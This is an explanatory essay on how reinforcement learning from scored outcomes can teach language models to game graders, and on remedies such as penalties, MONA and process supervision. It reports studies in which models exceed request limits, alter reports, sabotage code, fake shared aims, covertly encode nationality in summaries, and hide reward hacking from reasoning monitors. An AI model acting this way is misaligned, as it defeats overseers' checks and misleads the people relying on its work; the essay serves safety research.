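1. The model writes several different answers to the same problem.
2. A program scores each answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software works out how far each score is above or below the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers with above-average scores become likelier and the others become less likely.
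5. It moves on to new problems and repeats the process many times.

If $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $\bar r$ the group's average and $s$ its standard deviation, the size of the push towards or away from that answer depends on

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Suppose two of eight answers are right, with right answers scored 1 and wrong ones 0. The average score is 0.25. Dividing each answer's difference from the average by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The calculation doesn't include how the model reached an answer, so a lucky guess counts as much as a careful derivation.

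### What verifier's law leaves out

Verifier's law, which ties AI's progress on a task to how easy the task is to check, comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, he lists five conditions that make training easier:

1. Everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at once.
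4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The score can rank solutions by how good they are.

One of Wei's examples, finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a given size, meets all five criteria. Devising a new diet doesn't meet them all, because it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, gives a shorter list in *Verifiability*: the model must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each.

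A task that meets these conditions is easy to train a model on, but not necessarily safe. One of Karpathy's examples of a verifiable task is maximising the time people spend watching videos. A recommendation system gets a precise score from every session, so it can learn to do this very well, but the score doesn't show whether people are glad they watched.

Wei's fourth condition, that the check closely tracks quality, comes closest to ruling out bad targets. But a check that does this for a model's current answers can still fail on the unusual answers that emerge during training. How much that matters depends on the kind of errors the check makes.

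### Picking the best of a thousand

Let $V$ be the true value of an answer and $\varepsilon$ the error in its score, so that the score is $S=V+\varepsilon$. If both follow normal distributions with mean zero and are independent, the expected true value of an answer with a given score is

$$E[V\mid S]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,S$$

where $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ are the two standard deviations. If both are 1, the expected true value is half the score. The best of 1,000 answers then has a score of about 4.6 and an expected true value of about 2.3. The score is twice as high as it should be, but the choice is still a good one, since even a perfect judge would only get an answer worth about 3.2. Choosing from a million answers instead would raise the expected true value to about 3.4, so searching harder still pays.

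The result is very different if the error has much heavier tails, as in a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve in which enormous errors are rare but not negligible. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers now typically scores about 460 because of a huge error, and its expected true value is below 0.01, hardly better than that of an answer picked at random. Choosing among a handful of answers still helps a little, so the expected true value rises at first and then falls back towards zero as the number of answers grows.

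Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published an early measurement of this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They optimised language models against a learned model of people's preferences, and used a larger preference model to stand in for the true value. As they optimised harder, the larger model's score rose and then fell, while the score they were optimising kept rising.

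A common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that without such a penalty a model may exploit weaknesses in the preference model instead of getting better. If the original model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

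$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

Suppose the original model gives a certain answer once in 10,000 tries, and the scorer mistakenly rates it 10 points above any other. With $\tau=1$, the trained model would give that answer 69% of the time. With $\tau=2$, that would fall to 1.5%, but the stronger penalty would also limit real improvements. The penalty therefore protects against small scoring errors but can fail when an error is large.

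Replacing the preference model with a program should make the scorer harder to exploit, but it doesn't remove the problem. Verma describes a training run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Even a simple pass/fail test can favour a trick. If honest attempts pass 2% of the time, and 0.5% of all attempts use a trick that always passes, a fifth of the passing answers use the trick. Each attempt at the trick is also 50 times as likely to be rewarded as an honest attempt.

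### Shortcuts learned from an accurate score

A score can also measure the work correctly and still encourage the model to break rules. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks in which this was bound to be tempting. In one of them, a model completes computing jobs partly by sending requests to an outside service. The instructions state how many requests it may send, but nothing stops it from sending more. The model can always finish the basic task within the limit. Let $V^*_c$ be the best score it can get while following the rules and $V^*_s$ the best it can get by breaking them. Shen kept only tasks where

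$$V^*_c<V^*_s$$

Shen trained two versions of a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on tasks of this kind. One version received only the task score as its reward, which measured real, verified work. The other also lost a point if it broke a rule at any stage. In the table, a "profitable violation" is a run that broke the rules and scored higher than any rule-abiding run could.

| | Before training | Trained on the score | Trained with the penalty |
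|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable violations | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Finished without breaking a rule | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done under the limit (1 = all) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done when extra requests were allowed | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on the score made the model better at the job, even when it was allowed more requests. A developer who looked only at the work would see that improvement but miss that the model had also learned to exceed its request limit whenever doing so raised its score. In another task, where the score came from reports the model could alter, the score rose almost to its maximum while the model did less of the repair work.

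Mixing in harmless tasks delayed the problem. When only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded rule-breaking, the model profitably broke the rules in 18.8% of runs, compared with 81.3% after the same amount of training on such tasks alone. But with more training on the same mixture, the rate reached 97.9%. So a developer who removes most of the faulty tasks from a training set may still get a model that breaks the rules nearly every time.

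In principle, the penalty works if it is larger than $V^*_s-V^*_c$, the amount the model gains by breaking the rules. If the best honest run scores 0.7 and the best dishonest run scores 1.0, any penalty above 0.3 makes the honest run score higher. The effect of training with the penalty also carried over to some new situations. On 32 unfamiliar tasks where the rules about evidence changed partway through, the model trained with the penalty finished safely 89.1% of the time, versus 53.1% for the model trained on the score alone. In a harder test, Shen trained on reporting tasks and tested on resource-sharing tasks. Profitable violations fell from 45.2% to 27.4%, so they were still common. Adding the penalty after the model had learned the shortcuts also helped only partly.

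Shen used simple tasks and a small model, and hasn't tested whether larger models would change by as much. The remedy also depends on detecting every violation. Shen could detect them all because the rules were part of the simulation. This is harder in real systems, because developers may not foresee every way an agent could cross a boundary. Shen cites an incident in which agents looking for solutions to their tasks got around their network isolation and into other organisations' systems.

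### Cheating that spreads

In Shen's experiment, the model mostly learned to break the kinds of rules it had gained from breaking, but *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, found that learning to cheat can lead to much worse behaviour. The researchers gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible. The model learned to reward hack, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. It also began to do harmful things that nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code.

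Standard safety training, which used ordinary conversations, made the model behave well in conversations but not when it worked as an agent. Three remedies did better: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last is called inoculation prompting. If the instructions allow a cheat, using it isn't disobedience, so the model is less likely to learn that disobedience is rewarded.

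*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes inoculation as only a partial remedy and cites later work in which models still generalised in undesirable ways. The Anthropic researchers had taught the model about the cheats beforehand. Their study is good evidence that cheating on tests can spread to worse behaviour, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

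### Siding with the grader

A model can also learn to reason about its grader (the program or model that scores its answers) and do whatever it expects the grader to reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) explains how this behavior, called reward-seeking, differs from reward hacking. In a well-known example of reward hacking, an AI playing a boat-racing game went round in circles because that earned points, though it had no concept of a reward. Conversely, a model might consider faking a test result but do the work properly only because it expects the grader to notice. It would be seeking reward without hacking, and its work would look exactly like that of a model whose goal was to help.

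To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader and looked at whether its behaviour changed too:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a grader that rewards one behaviour and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, that prefers the opposite.
2. They trained a copy of the model on these documents.
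3. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

If $R(G_f,D_{\neg f})$ is how often a copy does $f$ after learning that the grader $G$ wants $f$ and the other authority $D$ doesn't, the measure is

$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

A positive number means the grader's wishes have more influence. The documents have to put the grader's wishes in conflict with someone else's, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users want the same thing. As a check, the researchers applied the method to models trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

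One experiment tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The late version already broke the promise at a rate close to 87% before it saw any documents about the grader, so its behaviour changed because it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty.

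The same trend appeared in choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader's preference more, while the balance between the other authorities changed little. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points to 86 in a version trained to hack rewards.

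These results come mostly from programming tasks and from models that OpenAI did not release in that form. In a replication, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. So training on verifiable rewards doesn't always produce reward-seeking. The o3 training run may have been longer or more varied, but the two studies don't establish which difference mattered.

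### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Researchers can't yet predict well what a model will do outside its training tasks. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put agents through more than 100 different training sequences and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments in order to look for general rules. Other researchers have borrowed ideas from evolutionary biology, treating a model's habits as traits that spread when they go along with high scores. In the simplest form, if $T$ measures a trait in each answer and $R$ is its reward, training changes the average level of the trait by an amount proportional to

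$$\mathrm{Cov}(T,R)$$

Training can reinforce a trait that correlates with high scores even if the trait doesn't cause them. If longer answers happen to be right more often, training makes answers longer even though the scoring program ignores length. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) kept the reward function the same and found that a trait became more or less common depending on how it correlated with good answers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applied an equation similar to the simulation's to a real model. From measurements taken before reinforcement learning, the equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

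*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a more general framework. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. The forum post *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can beat other strategies if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at first.

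A rough calculation shows how training on more kinds of task can favour working out what the grader rewards over habits suited to one kind of task. Suppose that thinking about the grader starts out 10,000 times rarer than each specialised habit, that each update rewarding a habit makes it 10% more common, and that training is limited to 100 updates. With ten kinds of task, each specialised habit gets 10 updates and becomes 2.6 times as common. Thinking about the grader helps with every task, so it gets all 100 updates and becomes about 13,800 times as common, which still leaves it about half as common as a specialised habit. With a hundred kinds of task, each specialised habit gets only one update, and thinking about the grader ends up 25% more common than any of them.

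The calculation assumes that what a model learns about graders in one task carries over to the rest. Good habits carry over too, since trying to do what the user wants is also useful in every task, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over honest effort. Reward-seeking has an advantage where the grader rewards something the user wouldn't want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the related point that models are far from certain to end up caring mainly about reward. Techniques such as inoculation prompting can help well-intentioned models score nearly as well as reward-seeking ones.

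### Would better verifiers be enough?

Outcome-based training can therefore go wrong because the score is wrong for the task, or because the model learns to pursue scores and does the same in other tasks. The seven tests deal mainly with wrong scores. Shen's reports fail the measure test because they can be altered, so the score doesn't track the repairs. The task that ignores the limit on requests fails the objective test because that limit is an omitted payoff. The pressure test covers tricks that appear only after the model has searched hard for a higher score.

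None of the tests directly covers a model that pursues scores on tasks other than the one it was trained on, because each test applies to one decision at a time. Proving theorems in Lean passes nearly all of them, yet a model trained on it could still learn to pursue what the checker accepts. The effect test comes closest if a developer treats the training itself as the action and asks whether anyone has measured its effect on the model's behaviour on other tasks. Measuring that effect means testing the model before and after training, as Højmark and colleagues did.

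There is good evidence that better verifiers help, and one view is that they are the main thing developers need. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. At first they scored each investigation separately, in two ways, and the auditor exploited both by manufacturing alarming findings or describing conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and included some models with no hidden bad behaviour. The auditor's quality score rose to 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6, and the auditor raised very few false alarms.

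Better verifiers should also reduce the advantage of reward-seeking. If a grader always rewarded exactly what the developer wanted, a model that reasoned about the grader would score no higher than one that just did the task. But it might score no lower either, in which case training would not remove the habit. The model would then behave well when it expected a good grader to check its work, but might behave differently when it expected a poor grader or none.

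It is also hard to know whether a verifier is good enough. Others can usually confirm a flaw quickly once someone points it out, but confirming that none remain means considering everything the model might try. Shen's results with the mixed tasks suggest that a minority of faulty tasks can do a lot of damage if training goes on long enough. Better verifiers would help with every task, but a developer also needs evidence about how the model behaves when the grader rewards something the user doesn't want.

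That evidence is hard to get from a model that detects it is being tested. When Højmark and colleagues described a conflict between grader and user directly in the prompt, one model sided with the user because it predicted graders would reward this.

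## Rewarding the steps or a grader's judgment instead of the outcome

Many important tasks have no outcome that a developer could safely reward. It may take decades to find out whether a policy was wise, and no record shows whether a court ruling was correct. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the research organisation Ought, propose process-based supervision instead. It rewards steps that a supervisor judges sound in advance, whatever their later results.

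People already trust some work because they understand how it was done. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding them, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Similarly, someone deciding whether to take iron supplements could define the question, search for studies, discard those that are badly designed or cover the wrong people, and combine the rest. A supervisor can judge each of these steps now, while the effects on health might take years to appear.

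Stuhlmüller and Byun see two advantages in rewarding the steps. AI could help with long-term planning, where results come late or never, and it would have no outcome measure to game. The second advantage is limited, because the supervisor's approval becomes the new target and a system can game that too. Their main protection is to keep each component small and understandable, which leaves little room for a hidden strategy.

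### Training an agent one step at a time

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also reinforces the earlier steps that led to it. An agent can therefore learn to use one step to prepare a cheat in a later one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method that removes this incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the method works like this:

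1. The agent takes one step, such as writing tests for a program.
2. An overseer, either a person or a model, scores how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
3. The training software adds this approval to any immediate reward for the step, and adjusts the agent using only that total.
4. The agent takes its next step, such as writing the program. The training software treats this as a separate task, so its reward doesn't reinforce the earlier step.

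If $r_i$ is the immediate reward for step $i$, $r^A_i$ the overseer's approval and $T$ the last step, the two methods train step $i$ to increase

$$\text{ordinary: } r_i+r_{i+1}+\dots+r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i+r^A_i$$

In one experiment, an agent wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then a program to pass them. A model graded the tests for correctness, and this grade counted a tenth as much as the share of tests the program passed. Suppose the program passes all the tests if they are trivial but only 60% if they are thorough. If both sets are correct, the trivial tests earn 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 with ordinary training, while the thorough ones earn 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. With MONA, the agent earns 0.1 for writing either set, so training doesn't favour the trivial tests.

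After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was asked to sort a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. The MONA agent earned less reward overall, but its programs did better on thorough tests that the researchers had withheld. The size of the effect may not carry over to normal use, because the researchers had told the model to program badly so that training had something to improve.

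### What the agent gives up

A second experiment measured the cost in score. An agent summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers wanted it to ignore the applicant's nationality, but built the data so that nationality gave the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow gave it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without nationality was

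$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4$$

The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the ordinary agent scored higher. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply but the MONA agent's did not. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but warned that an English teacher with identical finances had very little money to spare.

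In this case the researchers wanted the agent to give up the lost score. But an agent trained with MONA would also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Ordinary training could discover that move because winning is a perfect measure of success at Go, but an overseer approving one move at a time would probably have rejected it. In theory MONA loses nothing if the overseer forecasts perfectly, but few overseers will. MONA also can't prevent a cheat that takes only one step, such as writing a program that looks up the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring.

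The overseer's quality matters a great deal. In a third experiment, an agent on a small grid could earn extra points by blocking a camera. With ordinary training, it cheated in 91.5% of runs. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task properly in 99.9% of runs. However, the approval came from a policy that already did the task perfectly. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that policy with simple overseers that had to learn what to approve. The best agent trained this way also never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original, so the agent may not have learned enough to do the task or to cheat.

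### Can a supervisor recognise a good step?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that an AI trained this way could achieve much on a long project. In his example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. That may be the right question, but a supervisor who hasn't followed the design can't distinguish it from many others that sound as sensible. Training rewards the question that looks best, whether or not it helps the aeroplane. To choose well, the supervisor might have to redo much of the project. MONA's experiments with language models had only two steps, so they don't test this objection.

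Byrnes accepts the narrow safety claim that if training never uses the real-world results of a step, it can't directly reinforce gaining money or influence in order to get better results. But this training does reward convincing the supervisor, and he expects the AI's explanations to drift towards manipulation wherever the supervisor can't check them.

His larger worry is that the AI may come to care about the long-term effects of its actions anyway. Supervisors approve steps partly because of their likely effects, so an AI that cared about those effects would usually score well, and training would reinforce that motive. In an unfamiliar situation, it might then pursue effects that no supervisor would approve of. As with reward-seeking, supervisors could not tell from good training scores which goal produced them. This is a strong objection to relying on process-based supervision alone, but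 it isn't a reason to prefer outcome-based training, which has the same problem.

### Rubrics and model graders

Having people judge every step is expensive, so a developer can use a model instead. The developer writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, and the model scores the work against it. This produces a score even for tasks with no single right answer, such as writing a summary or an essay.

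Both of MONA's language-model experiments used graders of this kind. The test grader gave 1 point if a test's input suited the problem and its expected answer was correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. Ten copies of the same easy test could get full marks, because the researchers had deliberately left variety out of the rubric. The loan rubric ran from 0, for a summary with no reference to nationality, to 10, for one that used nationality to guide the decision. This rubric had the right criterion, but the grader could not detect the violation. The ordinary agent's decisions depended on nationality, yet its average penalty was below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. Adding a missing criterion to a rubric does little good if the grader can't detect violations of it.

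The model seems to have avoided mentioning nationality before training began, so the penalty probably did not teach the agent to hide it. The researchers once reversed the penalty by accident, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, and the results were much the same.

Model graders can still improve work that has no checkable answer, as Rosu and Wang's judge did once it compared investigations in pairs. But a grader needs some skill at the task. Even the best model in *TASTE* may have done little better than guess on research proposals, so a model grader's rewards for similar proposals would be mostly noise.

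The forum post *why do models task game* reports that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends partly on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success earns points. Such gaming is hard to measure because people and model judges can both miss it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known cheats into programming tasks so that a program can record when an agent uses one. A developer could test a grader in the same way, by counting how many of the planted cheats it catches, though the grader might still miss cheats that nobody planted.

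### Penalties on a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and a grader can read it for signs of cheating. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) showed that GPT-4o could monitor a stronger model, o3-mini, this way on programming tasks. Reading the reasoning can work far better than looking only at actions and answers. The monitor's verdict can also be used as a training reward. OpenAI found that this helped when the training was light, but according to thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, heavier training taught models to hide their intentions.

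Google later did something similar by accident in a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

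If the number of hacks rose from 100 to 126, the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Much of the 61% drop in such words must have come from the model using fewer of them per hack. Anyone who monitored the run by counting those words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

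In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although this is only one comparison. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Google's run still rewarded results, so it doesn't rule out process-based supervision. If a shortcut adds $g$ to the reward and mentioning it subtracts $c$, a model gains $g-c$ for taking the shortcut and mentioning it, $g$ for taking it silently and nothing for avoiding it, so training favours taking it silently. MONA removes $g$ when the shortcut raises the reward only in a later step. Scoring the steps is not enough to remove $g$. The ordinary agents in the *MONA* experiments also received a score for each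 step, but the final reward still reinforced the step that prepared the cheat.

### Training only the parts that can be scored

A developer can also divide the task, train on outcomes only for the parts that pass the seven tests, and let people choose the aims and make the final decision. Anthropic's safety research agents worked partly this way, since they improved scores on benchmarks that people had chosen.

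Stuhlmüller and Byun describe a business adviser that combines the two kinds of training. It learns to propose actions that people judged sound in advance, and a model trained on long-term results chooses between proposals that look about equally good. If that model has learned a bad proxy, the damage is limited because it can only choose among actions people would consider reasonable.

Dividing a task works well when the parts are independent, but an early part often limits what people can decide later. For example, a city might use software to shortlist three of four building projects by how much money they would save. Officials, who also consider the benefit to residents, can then choose only from those three.

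| Project | Savings | Benefit to residents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| B | $9 million | $2 million | $11 million |
| C | $8 million | $1 million | $9 million |
| D | $7 million | $8 million | $15 million |

The software removes D, the best option, so the officials see only A, B and C. They choose B, which is worth $4 million less than D. This happens even though the forecast of savings was perfect and people made the final decision.

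A scored part can also sway whoever makes the final decision. In a test close to this, Farquhar and colleagues gave each loan summary to a separate model, which they did not train, and rewarded the agent according to that model's decision. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the separate model's decisions came to depend on nationality. The experiment didn't test people, but such summaries might sway a loan officer too.

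Scoring the summary only for accuracy and completeness would remove this incentive, but it would also discard evidence about which summaries lead to good decisions. A better-informed judge might not solve the problem. Farquhar and colleagues point out that traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, and their forecast would reinforce the trick.

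It may also be hard to keep the parts separate. Training them together can almost always improve any single overall measure, so Stuhlmüller and Byun expect strong pressure to do it, even though people could then no longer understand each part on its own. A developer can look for hidden links between the parts by changing a fact that shouldn't matter, as *MONA* does with nationality, and checking whether the final decision changes. This test only detects links that involve facts someone thought to change.
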